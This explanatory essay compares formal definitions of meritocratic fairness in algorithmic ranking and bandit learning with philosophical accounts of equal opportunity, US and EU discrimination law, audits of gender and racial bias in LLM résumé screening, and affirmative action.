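A selector, such as a lender, never knows people's merits exactly. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) therefore defines fairness by what the available evidence implies. The selector states a probability distribution over everyone's merits. If a person has probability ρ of being among the top k by merit under that distribution, a fair ranking must place that person in the top k with probability at least ρ. A weaker version requires only φρ, where a policymaker could set φ between 0 and 1.

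Suppose merit means the true repayment rate, and the lender has made 100 loans to each of the three types of applicant, with observed repayment rates of 51, 50 and 20 percent. If the lender had no strong opinion beforehand, the probability of being the best type is about 56 percent for Eva's and 44 percent for Finn's. The lender must choose Eva and Finn with these probabilities. After 10,000 loans to each type with the same repayment rates, the probabilities would be 92 and 8 percent. With φ = 0.5 and only 100 loans per type, Finn would be entitled to a 22 percent chance, and the lender could give Eva the remaining 78 percent.

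If merit instead means actual repayment, as when Singh and colleagues define a job applicant's merit as future performance, the rule gives the calibrated chances, and Finn keeps his 40.5 percent however much data the lender collects. When merit means the repayment rate, his chance shrinks toward zero as the data grows, so a tiny advantage in that rate again decides the outcome.

A selector can satisfy this rule from the first decision by drawing one set of merits from its distribution and ranking people by them. The rule measures fairness against the selector's current beliefs, so there is no unfairness during learning to forbid or count. If those beliefs are biased against a group, the decisions will be too. Singh and colleagues reply that every algorithm contains such judgments and that theirs at least makes them explicit. For example, an admissions officer who thinks tutoring inflates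 wealthy applicants' scores would have to say by how much, and others could dispute the figure.

This approach conflicts with the 2016 rule in two ways. After 100 loans of each type, it gives Eva a better chance than Finn despite a 44 percent probability that Finn is the better applicant. The 2016 rule would require equal chances until the lender was nearly certain. The two approaches also differ on rare but great successes. Suppose one research project has a known merit of 1, and another has a 1 percent chance of a merit of 200 and otherwise has a merit of 0. The risky project's expected merit is 2, so the 2016 rule forbids favoring the safe one. Singh and colleagues allow the risky project at most a 1 percent chance of funding, because it is the better of the two only 1 percent of the time. They argue that a funder who wants such projects should change its definition of merit.

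In another of their examples, a job portal has identified the good majority candidate, who has a merit of 1. One of n minority candidates is slightly better, but the portal can't tell which, and the others have a merit of 0. The majority candidate is never the best, so a fully fair portal must choose at random among the minority candidates. With 50 of them, the expected merit of its choice falls from 1 to about 0.02. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it gives the portal a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates. Until it does, a slight difference in merit leaves employers with poor recommendations and the good majority candidate with none.

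The losses were much smaller in their tests. On movie ratings, full fairness lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point. At a computer science conference in 2020, 213 participants received paper recommendations ranked by estimated relevance, and 248 received a fair ranking. The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers that hardly anyone saw, and the two groups looked at almost the same number of pages. With so few users, the study could have missed moderate effects on other behavior.

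Dwork, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning from Outcomes* (2019), doubt that data can support comparisons between individuals. Suppose half of a university's applicants are certain to graduate and half are certain to fail, but nothing in their files distinguishes them. A random ranking fits the data as well as the true one. Their definition of fairness therefore protects groups. In the simplest case, two groups are the same size, and one dominates the other if each of its members can be paired with a lower-ranked member of the other. A fair ranking allows this only if the dominant group's average success rate is at least as high, within a tolerance. The condition applies to every pair in a large collection of groups.

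A ranking by true quality always passes this test, but a ranking can pass and still treat individuals unfairly. Suppose everyone in one group has an 80 percent chance of graduating and everyone else has a 50 percent chance. A scoring method could score the first group correctly and give everyone else a 0 or a 1 by coin toss. Its average score would be nearly right for every large group chosen in advance, yet it would rank about half of the others above the stronger group. Dwork, Kim and colleagues fix this by also checking groups that the ranking itself creates, such as everyone with the same rank.

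### The highest percentile, learned through one's own choices

*Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, by Grazzi and colleagues, defines merit as a person's percentile within their own group. A fair policy always chooses the applicant with the highest percentile. If Eva is at the 70th percentile of her group, Finn at the 90th of his and Gus at the 95th of his, Gus gets the loan. This conflicts with the 2016 rule when quality means expected reward. If quality means percentile, the policy satisfies the rule and is stricter, because it excludes lotteries between unequal applicants. A tiny advantage in percentile is still enough to decide who gets the loan on a given day.

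By definition, percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 within every group. If one applicant comes from each of k groups each day and their qualities are independent, each group will therefore have the highest percentile on 1/k of the days over time. The rule produces statistical parity without requiring it, but the lender permanently loses repayments whenever the groups' quality distributions differ.

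Kearns and colleagues assumed that the selector sees everyone's score before choosing. In Grazzi and colleagues' setting, the lender sees only the noisy results of its own choices, so it has to learn both how applications predict quality and how quality is distributed in each group. Their algorithm, Fair-Greedy, estimates the weights from the first half of its past rounds and uses them to score the applicants from the second half. It then compares each new applicant with these earlier applicants from the same group and picks the new applicant with the highest estimated percentile. The algorithm needs no separate exploration because it chooses every group equally often on average.

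The algorithm can't choose the applicant with the best percentile in every round, so Grazzi and colleagues define regret as the total difference between the best percentile and the chosen one. Ignoring logarithms, this regret is at most of order k³ + √(dT), where k is the number of groups, d the number of items per application and T the number of rounds. The k³ term does not grow with T, whereas in the bound for FairBandits k³ multiplies T under the square root. With ten groups, 20 items and 100,000 rounds, the two terms are 1,000 and about 1,400. The algorithm learns faster than FairBandits, but while learning it may pass over people for applicants with a lower percentile, which FairBandits is designed to avoid.

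The proof assumes that applicants from different groups are independent and that quality varies continuously. In a test on US census data, Grazzi and colleagues drew ten people per round from the six largest ethnic groups and used a linear estimate of income as the reward. Fair-Greedy chose about the same percentage of candidates from every group, while two algorithms that maximized reward chose less often from four of the six.

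### When merit depends on who else is chosen

All of these rules assign merit to each person separately. But when a firm hires a team, each person's contribution depends on who else is hired. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four engineers. Alice and Bob together are worth 2 to the firm, Alice and Carlos 1, and Carlos and David 1. Every other selection, including any single person, is worth 0.

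They measure merit by a person's expected marginal contribution, which is the average amount by which adding the person would change the value of the selection. The average depends on which selections the firm's policy makes, and with what probabilities:

EMCᵢ = Σ π(S) × [U(S with i) − U(S)],

where π(S) is the probability of selecting the set S and U(S) is its value. The Shapley value, a classic way to divide the proceeds of cooperation, is the special case in which the policy favors nobody. It gives Alice 1/6, Bob and Carlos 0, and David −1/6. But a sensible firm would never choose David without Alice, because replacing him with her is never worse. If it chooses at random among the 12 remaining selections, the contributions are 3/12 for Alice, 1/12 for Bob, −1/12 for Carlos and −2/12 for David. Bob now ranks above Carlos because the firm no longer considers pairing Carlos with David alone.

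A policy is meritocratic in this sense if it meets two conditions. Under swap stability, if one person has a better chance of being chosen than another, choosing only the first must be worth at least as much as choosing only the second. Under local stability, the firm can't gain by always adding any one person. When people's values add up, swap stability is the 2016 rule with looser treatment of ties, so the lender may always choose Eva over Finn. When people interact, swap stability and the 2016 rule can conflict, since someone with little value alone may be very valuable in a team.

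A policy that always picks a best possible set is meritocratic under this definition, but so are some much worse policies. Always choosing Carlos and David qualifies because no single replacement or addition would improve the set, even though choosing Alice and Bob would be worth twice as much. Hiring everyone also qualifies, even when it is worth nothing, because everyone has the same chance of being hired and nobody is left to add. The 2016 rule has a similar weakness, since a lottery satisfies it.

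Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their definition on admissions to a five-year master's program at a Norwegian university, simulated from real applications and exam results from 2017 to 2020. The simulated faculty learned to predict grades in three compulsory courses from 5,000 past students and then chose among 200 applicants. To value an intake, they took the logarithm of its total grades in each course, added the three logarithms, and subtracted 0.05 per student. The logarithm makes a student more valuable if she is strong where the others are weak. It also makes each further student add less, so a faculty choosing among equally good applicants would stop at about 60.

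Methods that decided on each applicant individually achieved the highest value and came close to being meritocratic. A single formula for everyone, based on four high school scores, achieved much less and badly violated swap stability because it couldn't account for who else was admitted. Limiting the gap between men's and women's admission rates to ten percentage points lowered the value and increased violations of swap stability for every method except random selection. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the limit makes the faculty select worse people over better ones. "Worse" here means less useful to this faculty's stated goal, so some conflict between the limit and merit follows from the definition whenever the limit changes who is selected. The study takes the prediction model as given and measures only how far the resulting decisions deviate from stability, so it does not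 examine fairness while the faculty is learning.

### Learning each person's part in a team's success

*Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (Sharma, Jain and Dhamal, 2026) combines collective merit with proportional sharing. In each round the selector chooses at most K people and sees only the team's total result. A person's K-Shapley value is the average increase in the team's value when that person joins, taken over all teams of K that include the person and all orders in which the members could join. Teams are limited to K because the selector can never observe larger ones. A fair policy chooses people in proportion to their K-Shapley values.

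Suppose a firm hires two of Eva, Finn and Gus to work independently on a problem. Their individual chances of solving it are 51, 50 and 20 percent, and the team succeeds if either member does. Eva adds 0.51 to the team's probability of success if she joins first, 0.255 if she joins after Finn and 0.408 if she joins after Gus. Her K-Shapley value is 0.421, while Finn's is 0.411 and Gus's is 0.150. Scaling these values to fill two places gives them selection chances of 86, 84 and 30 percent. With only one place, the rule gives each candidate a chance proportional to their quality.

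These chances satisfy the 2016 rule if quality means the K-Shapley value, but they can conflict with it if quality means what someone achieves alone. Each of the four engineers is worth 0 alone, so under the second definition the rule would require equal chances. Their K-Shapley values instead give Alice a 75 percent chance of one of the two places, Bob and Carlos 50 percent each, and David 25 percent. Bob and Carlos tie because the average counts all pairs equally, including those a sensible firm would avoid.

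Fair chances for individuals also don't determine which teams form. The firm could choose Alice and Bob half of the time, Alice and Carlos a quarter of the time, and Carlos and David a quarter of the time, for an average value of 1.5. If it instead chose equally often among Alice and Bob, Alice and Carlos, Alice and David, and Bob and Carlos, each person's chance of being chosen would stay the same, but the average value would be only 0.75.

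Sharma and colleagues measure unfairness during learning as regret, the total deviation from the fair chances over T rounds, adjusted for team size. They prove that in the worst case this regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), and that their algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues achieve a rate of √T when the selector sees each chosen option's own result. Over 100 million rounds, ignoring constants, the two rates give about 215,000 and 10,000. The rates differ because a team's total gives little information about each member.

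The algorithm, IW-KSVFair, builds each team one person at a time and records the increase at each step. It gives more weight to teams that its own policy rarely selects, because its data would otherwise overrepresent the people it already selects often. It also chooses some teams completely at random to keep learning about everyone. In experiments, removing either the weighting or the random selection greatly increased unfairness.

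Sharma and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. One was choosing teams of five from 20 simulated candidates, and the other was choosing ten people in a 534-person Facebook network to spread a message. After 100 million rounds, each person's selection rate matched their merit almost perfectly. Even with 20 candidates, one run of the exact algorithm took about 21 hours because there are 15,504 possible teams of five. A faster approximation did nearly as well on the 20 candidates and was the only version they could run on the Facebook network, but their proof doesn't cover the approximation.

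## Equal opportunity in philosophy and in employment law

Every version of the rule so far takes people's qualifications as they are at the time of selection. Philosophers disagree about whether fair selection at that point is enough for equality of opportunity. Employment law also aims at equality of opportunity, but it can allow selections that break the meritocratic rule and prohibit selections that follow it.

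### Fair contests and fair life chances

Formal equality of opportunity means that anyone may compete for a position and the best qualified applicant gets it. Family background, race and sex don't count as qualifications. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) calls this the principle of fair contests and contrasts it with the principle of fair life chances, under which a person's lifetime prospects should not depend on such arbitrary factors.

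The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that shows the difference. Its most desirable positions are for warriors, and anyone may compete for them. But only the children of warriors get the food and training to become strong fighters, so they win. The contest is formally fair, yet children from other families have no realistic chance.

John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, from 1971, requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social origin. A society can achieve this only if it gives all children comparable opportunities to develop their talents.

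In their earlier paper, Arif Khan and colleagues describe two problems with purely formal equality. Before a competition, people can turn privilege into qualifications, as the warriors' children do. After it, the winners gain experience that helps them win the next one. Suppose investment banks give women smaller portfolios and slower promotions. When a senior post opens, the men have better qualifications, and a bank can promote one of them on merit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", because a real difference in qualifications hides the original discrimination. The meritocratic rule allows the bank to choose the man with certainty if he would do the senior job better.

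### Is the rule Rawlsian?

Joseph and colleagues quote Rawls's principle in their November 2016 draft and present their rule as a mathematical version of it. Both require equal prospects for people who are equal in some respect, whatever their background. But Rawls compares people by their talent and willingness to use it, while the rule uses expected reward, which also depends on schooling, connections and family money.

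Suppose two loan applicants are equally talented and careful, but one has wealthy parents who would help in a crisis. That applicant has a 90 percent chance of repaying and the other a 75 percent chance. The rule lets the lender choose the first every time. Under Rawls's principle, the parents' wealth should make no difference to the applicants' prospects.

The rule is closer to formal equality, but it is weaker because it also permits a lottery, whereas formal equality gives the position to the most qualified person. The rule is also stricter about honest mistakes. An employer that judges everyone by relevant qualifications but makes a mistake has arguably still held a fair contest, yet it has violated the rule.

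The 2016 model also allows for tests that are less accurate for some groups, such as the SAT when only some students can pay for preparation. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin proposes adjusting the results of people whom a test systematically underestimates, which he calls "formal-plus" equality of opportunity. A selector that learns a separate quality function for each group would make this adjustment automatically, to the extent that the groups match the differences in preparation. But the adjustment corrects only errors in measurement, so a talented student from a poor school who really would get lower grades at university still counts as less qualified under the rule.

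Three of the rule's four inventors later acknowledged this limit in *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017), which states that the rule does not address inequities "outside the model". If past injustice has lowered one group's expected payoff for every possible application, and the applications contain no further information, the rule permits a lender to favor the other group. The paper describes the rule as aligned with "(apparent) meritocracy". The word "meritocratic" in the 2018 title is therefore more accurate than "Rawlsian".

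One defense of the original label is that no lender or employer could put Rawls's principle into practice alone. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that by the time an automated system makes its decision, it is too late to give people the opportunities they needed to build qualifications. Selection by merit could be the last stage of a system that gave everyone those opportunities earlier.

Other researchers have tried to build Rawls's principle into the selection itself. They assume that talent and motivation are equally common in every group, and conclude that a fair selection should have the same success rate for each, which is statistical parity. Researchers have drawn two conflicting rules from the same principle, depending on whether they accept present qualifications as a fair basis for selection.

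### Title VII and the *Griggs* case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main American law against discrimination at work. It prohibits an employer from refusing to hire people, or treating them worse, because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and whether it has occurred depends on the employer's reason for the decision.

Disparate impact goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* At one North Carolina plant, the company had employed black workers only in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than any job in the other departments. When Title VII took effect in 1965, the company opened the other departments to them but required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had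 finished high school, compared with 12 percent of black men. Employees who had entered the better-paid departments before these requirements existed continued to do their jobs well without meeting them.

The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had intended to discriminate. A requirement that excludes many more black applicants is lawful only if it is a business necessity, meaning that it must relate to job performance. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that tests must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

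Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII in 1991. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, notes that the theory has also applied to housing and credit, so it can affect lenders too. A case normally has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity between groups.
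2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Joseph and colleagues quote Burger's opinion to show that their rule fits American law. Burger wrote that Congress wanted qualifications to be the controlling factor and had not told employers to prefer the less qualified. But the company lost because it had not shown that its requirements measured qualifications. Title VII also does not prohibit every preference for a less qualified person, only those with certain reasons or effects.

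### The rule and the law compared

The two standards give different results in some ordinary cases.

| Hiring decision | Meritocratic rule | Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| The employer picks the best applicant, partly because he is white | follows it | unlawful |
| The employer honestly misjudges two applicants and picks the weaker one | breaks it | lawful |
| The owner picks a friend's daughter over a stronger applicant | breaks it | usually lawful |
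| The employer uses a valid test with unequal pass rates, though an equally good test has a smaller gap | follows it | may be unlawful |

In the first two cases, legality depends on the reason for the decision. Since 1991, an employer has violated Title VII if race was one motive for a decision, even if there were others. Whether a decision satisfies the rule depends only on the applicants' chances of being chosen and their true qualities. The same difference applies to the separate quality functions of the 2016 model. An employer that gave a college degree more weight for one race than for another might satisfy the rule, but it would probably be treating people differently because of their race.

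The owner who hires a friend's daughter violates the meritocratic rule because a better applicant had a smaller chance of being hired. If all the applicants are white women, for example, and the choice has nothing to do with religion or national origin, this is not discrimination under Title VII. The law leaves employers free to make many bad choices. Nachbar's *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* describes discrimination law as a side constraint, which limits how people may pursue their own goals without setting a goal for them. The meritocratic rule is also a side constraint, but it leaves less freedom because it applies to every pair of applicants.

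For the last case in the table, suppose an employer can choose between two tests that predict job performance equally well. It would hire 50 percent of white applicants and 25 percent of black applicants with the first test, and 45 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of black applicants with the second. With either test, people with higher scores do better work on average, and the employer hires everyone who scores above a cutoff.

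The employer follows the meritocratic rule whichever test it uses, because the rule doesn't determine what information a selector should collect. The choice matters under Title VII, because the 1978 federal hiring guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The ratio is 0.5 for the first test and about 0.89 for the second. If the employer insists on the first test, rejected applicants can win at the third step.

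The two standards also require different kinds of evidence. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, and both scores and performance follow bell curves. The higher scorer of two random applicants will then be the better worker only about 60 percent of the time. Ranking people by this test can still satisfy the rule if average performance rises with the score and the application contains no other information. But the employer must be almost certain that, for every pair of scores it treats differently, people with the higher score perform better on average. Studies that validate a test for a job usually show only that performance rises with scores overall.

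A disparate impact claim starts from group statistics, but the law also protects individuals. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black candidates for promotion passed a written test about two-thirds as often as white candidates. The state then promoted 22.9 percent of all black candidates and 13.5 percent of white candidates, and argued that the final result showed no discrimination against black candidates. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because a good result for the group did not help the people an unjustified test had excluded. Joseph and colleagues object to statistical parity for a similar reason.

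### Testing résumé screeners with equal candidates

Outsiders usually can't check whether an employer follows the meritocratic rule because they don't know the applicants' true quality. Audits with invented applicants partly avoid this problem. The auditor submits the same résumé under different names and sees whether the results differ. If the names are irrelevant to quality, the applicants are equally good and the rule requires equal chances.

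In his 2025 study *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado gave 22 language models job descriptions from 70 professions, each with two suitable résumés, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. The models had to pick one candidate. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time so that men and women had the same qualifications overall. The models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When they instead rated each résumé separately, the difference between men and women was negligible, so a forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large difference in who gets the job.

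Most of the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. This violates the rule just as clearly, but if the order is random, it harms no protected group and is not legally discrimination.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit, in which five models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Women received higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, while black men received lower scores than comparable candidates. If an employer used a cutoff score for hiring, these differences could change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points. Newer models have replaced those in both audits, so the figures may not describe current systems.

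Such audits can reveal unequal treatment of equals, but they don't test whether a system ranks unequal candidates correctly, so a screener that chose by lottery would pass. The audits also assume that identical résumés indicate equal quality, whoever submits them. In the 2016 model, identical applications from different groups can differ in quality, so treating them differently need not violate the rule, even though it would be strong evidence of disparate treatment in court.

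### American policy since April 2025

In *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order dated April 23 and numbered 14281, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible. The order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability, including under Title VII, and to review pending cases and existing court orders that rely on it. It also directs the attorney general to start repealing the disparate-impact parts of the civil rights regulations for federally funded programs.

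According to the order, employers fear lawsuits over unequal results, so they balance their workforce by race and avoid useful tests. This concern is reasonable, because proving that a test is valid costs money, an employer can't be sure a court will accept the proof, and dropping the test may be cheaper even if the test picks better workers. But the order describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, which gives little weight to the employer's right to justify the test. The Leadership Conference, in *Trump's Executive Order*, accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law.

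The order doesn't define merit or require employers to choose the better qualified applicant. An employer whose useless test excludes black applicants at a much higher rate would face less federal enforcement, even though hiring with that test isn't meritocratic. The order also calls for guidance on access to jobs for people without a college education. The unnecessary diploma requirement in *Griggs* limited access to jobs in a similar way.

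In June 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. According to the law firm Felhaber, in *U.S. Department of Justice "Declares" EEOC's Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*, the opinion mainly targets the 1978 hiring guidelines. The department's lawyers argue that the guidelines impose liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers to take race into account.

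Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the DOJ opinion proposes three changes. Applicants would have to prove that an employer's practice, rather than outside factors, caused a disparity. Any alternative they suggested would have to serve the employer equally well. Finally, employers would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks relate to the job.

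The last change would make it easier to use tests that don't measure merit. Under the meritocratic rule, an employer may not favor high scorers until it has strong evidence that they are better, but the opinion would let it favor them without evidence unless someone showed that the test was irrational or arbitrary.

Several agencies have acted on the new policy. The Education Department has withdrawn its disparate-impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC voted on July 21, 2026 to scrap the reports in which employers disclose the makeup of their workforce. Unequal results are harder to detect without group statistics. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to defend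 the reports while the proposal was open for comment.

On October 8, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Screening by criminal record is a neutral practice that can exclude some groups much more often than others. But hiding the records from employers can also lead to discrimination. Arif Khan and colleagues cite field studies in which employers who couldn't see individual records guessed from group membership instead, which hurt young black men without a record and helped white applicants with one.

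The EEOC has also sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency has already withdrawn guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

These changes affect federal enforcement but don't change Title VII itself. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the June opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits against employers, and state laws still apply, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). These options matter because the EEOC brings few cases. The employment law firm Littler (2026) counted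 about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking hiring tools for unintended bias. An employer that stops may please the federal government but be less prepared for a private lawsuit. Former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

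### Hiring systems in the European Union

EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, does not require intent. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives set similar rules for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment.

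The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that make or use hiring software. It classifies systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their makers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, state how accurate the system is and make human oversight possible. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

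None of this amounts to the meritocratic rule. A maker can test for bias between groups and report the system's average accuracy even if the system ranks many pairs of individuals in the wrong order. The Act also doesn't require an employer to choose at random when the evidence doesn't show which of two candidates is better.

### Paying decision makers to follow the rule

Without a legal duty, a lender has little reason to follow the rule while it is learning, because the lotteries cost it money. Kannan and colleagues ask how much a regulator or an online platform would have to pay to make up for this.

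Their examples are Prosper, a website where individuals lend to one another, and Airbnb, where people rent out their homes. These platforms can't dictate whom a user chooses, but they may want the choices to be fair. Prosper also has to explain refusals under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is difficult because each refusal combines the decisions of many lenders.

Most users make such choices only occasionally, so they pick whoever looks best now and have no interest in exploring. Kannan and colleagues cite a study of Airbnb which found that hosts with no previous minority guests were more likely to discriminate. In the model, all users see the same past results and use them to estimate each applicant's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator can offer a payment for choosing a particular applicant. Users then pick the applicant with the highest sum of estimated reward and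 payment, breaking ties in favor of the larger payment.

If the regulator sees everything the users see, it can copy FairBandits. It finds the groups chained to the top one, draws one of them at random, and offers just enough to make up for that group's lower estimate. In the earlier example, groups A, B and C had repayment rates of 0.71, 0.58 and 0.46. If a repaid loan is worth $100 to the lender, the regulator pays nothing when it draws A, $13 when it draws B and $25 when it draws C, an average of about $12.70 per loan. The lottery lasted about 7,900 loans, so the total would be about $100,000, the same amount the lender would otherwise lose.

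In general, the bound on the total cost is the same as the regret bound for FairBandits, which is √(k³T) for k groups and T loans, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For ten groups and 100,000 loans, the bound in this example is $10 per loan. If users judge applications by weighted sums of d items, the bound is d times as large. In both cases, the average payment falls towards zero as the number of loans grows. The payments also help the users collectively, because the lotteries provide data that no single user would have paid to collect.

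The cost is much higher if the regulator sees only which groups get the loans, and not the repayments or the lenders' estimates. With three or more groups, it must pay the full value of a repaid loan in every round, or $10 million for 100,000 loans. The regulator knows nothing at first, so only an equal lottery is sure to be fair. To guarantee that lottery whatever lenders believe, it has to pay them to choose a randomly drawn applicant, and the payment it offers must be as large as the biggest possible difference between two estimates. Lenders always accept, so their choices reveal nothing about their estimates. The regulator therefore learns nothing and has to pay the same amount in the next round, and the lenders never stop choosing at random.

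Smaller payments can be unfair. Suppose C looks excellent, A and B are equally good but worse than C, and bad luck has pushed B's estimate slightly below A's. A payment can then be large enough to make users choose A over C but too small to make them choose B over C. If the regulator offers such a payment to A and B equally often, A is more likely to be chosen than B, although the two are equally good.

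With only two groups, the regulator can learn from a refusal. It knows how many loans each group has received, so it can calculate how uncertain the users' estimates are. It then offers a payment for the randomly drawn group that is large enough to outweigh this uncertainty. If users refuse the payment, the other group's lead must be too large to be due to chance, so that group is better and the regulator can permanently stop paying. The total cost is only of order √T.

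With more groups, the regulator can also bring the loss back down to order √(k³T) by tolerating up to roughly k² ln(k/δ) unfair rounds, ignoring constants. For ten groups and δ = 0.05, this allows about 530 unfair rounds, regardless of how many loans follow. Joseph and colleagues reject this kind of allowance.

Even this compromise fails if applications differ from day to day and the regulator can't see them. Kannan and colleagues prove that with three or more groups, there are cases in which every round is either unfair or costly. With three groups, each fair round costs the regulator about two-thirds of the highest possible reward on average, or $67 in the example. The result assumes an unfavorable sequence of applications, and they leave open whether the problem is easier with random applicants. A regulator that wants a guarantee at a moderate cost therefore needs access to the applications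 and repayment records. It would also have to pay more if users avoided a group out of prejudice, because these payments make up only for differences in expected reward.

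## Affirmative action and the measurement of merit

Affirmative action ranges from advertising jobs in new places to reserving some of them for members of a disadvantaged group. Meritocratic fairness forbids giving a less qualified person a better chance than a more qualified one, and only some kinds of affirmative action do that. The claim that an employer must choose between the two also assumes that the employer can tell who is less qualified.

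### Which measures break the rule

Outreach doesn't violate meritocratic fairness, because the rule compares only people who have already applied. An employer may advertise wherever it likes, offer training or encourage particular people to apply. The exception is the version for long-term decisions, where recruiting from a broader pool can be one of the actions the rule compares.

A preference between two equally good candidates breaks the rule, because equal quality requires equal chances. In Britain, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 allows an employer to choose a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group over an equally qualified one, provided that the step is proportionate and the employer has no policy of always doing so. The Rawlsian draft, which is looser about ties, would also allow this.

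Exact ties are rare, but employers often can't tell candidates apart, so a tie-break can be a strong preference when the evidence is weak. Suppose the confidence intervals of twenty finalists overlap in a single chain, and four of the finalists belong to an underrepresented group. The rule requires a lottery, which gives one of those four a 20 percent chance of getting the job. If the employer instead treats all twenty as tied and always prefers the group, that chance rises to 100 percent.

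A quota violates meritocratic fairness when it changes who gets the jobs. If an employer reserves three of its ten jobs for group B, but only one of the ten best applicants comes from B, two people from B get jobs ahead of better applicants from A.

The rule still lets an employer raise a group's share considerably. Suppose 100 applicants can do the work well enough and 20 of them come from B. The employer may fill all ten jobs by lottery from these 100. B then gets two jobs on average instead of one, and no applicant has a better chance than someone more qualified.

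An employer or lender can also use the conditional discrimination loophole to favor the disadvantaged group. In an earlier lending example, A had the better applicant on 70 percent of days and B on 30 percent. A lender that picks B's applicant whenever B's is better, and draws lots whenever A's is better, makes 65 percent of its loans to B. The lender strongly favors B but never gives the worse applicant a better chance than the better one.

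The rule sometimes requires a selector to score groups differently. If a college degree predicts repayment better in one group than in another, a lender can follow the rule only by using a separate formula for each group or a lottery. Ranking people within their own groups, as FairTop does, is consistent with the rule if quality means percentile but can violate it if quality means expected reward.

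### A rule that protects one group

In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) mention that their definition can easily be relaxed to a one-sided version. In this version, no applicant from outside a chosen group G may have a better chance of being selected than an equally good or better applicant from G.

If G's applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying and the other applicant has a 72 percent chance, the lender may not favor the other applicant. If the figures are reversed, the lender may choose either applicant with certainty. A lender that always picks G's applicant therefore complies, and needs no data. Quotas and tie-breaks in favor of G comply too. When the lender can't tell who is better, it may give G's applicant any chance of being chosen from one half upwards, so it can also explore in G's favor.

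This version removes the conflict with affirmative action by withdrawing protection from everyone outside G, including people with disadvantages of their own, such as a poor applicant from a mostly prosperous group. Whether this is acceptable depends on what one thinks such rules are for. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) describes a long dispute among American lawyers about the purpose of discrimination law. On the "anticlassification" view, the law should protect each individual from different treatment because of race or sex. Supporters of the "antisubordination" view think it should improve the position of groups that others have kept down. The one-sided rule suits only the second view. The full rule is closer to the first because it protects members of every group, although it allows different formulas for different groups.

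### When the record of performance is biased

So far we have assumed that the employer measures quality accurately. The rule protects people according to their true quality, but an algorithm can learn only from the results it records.

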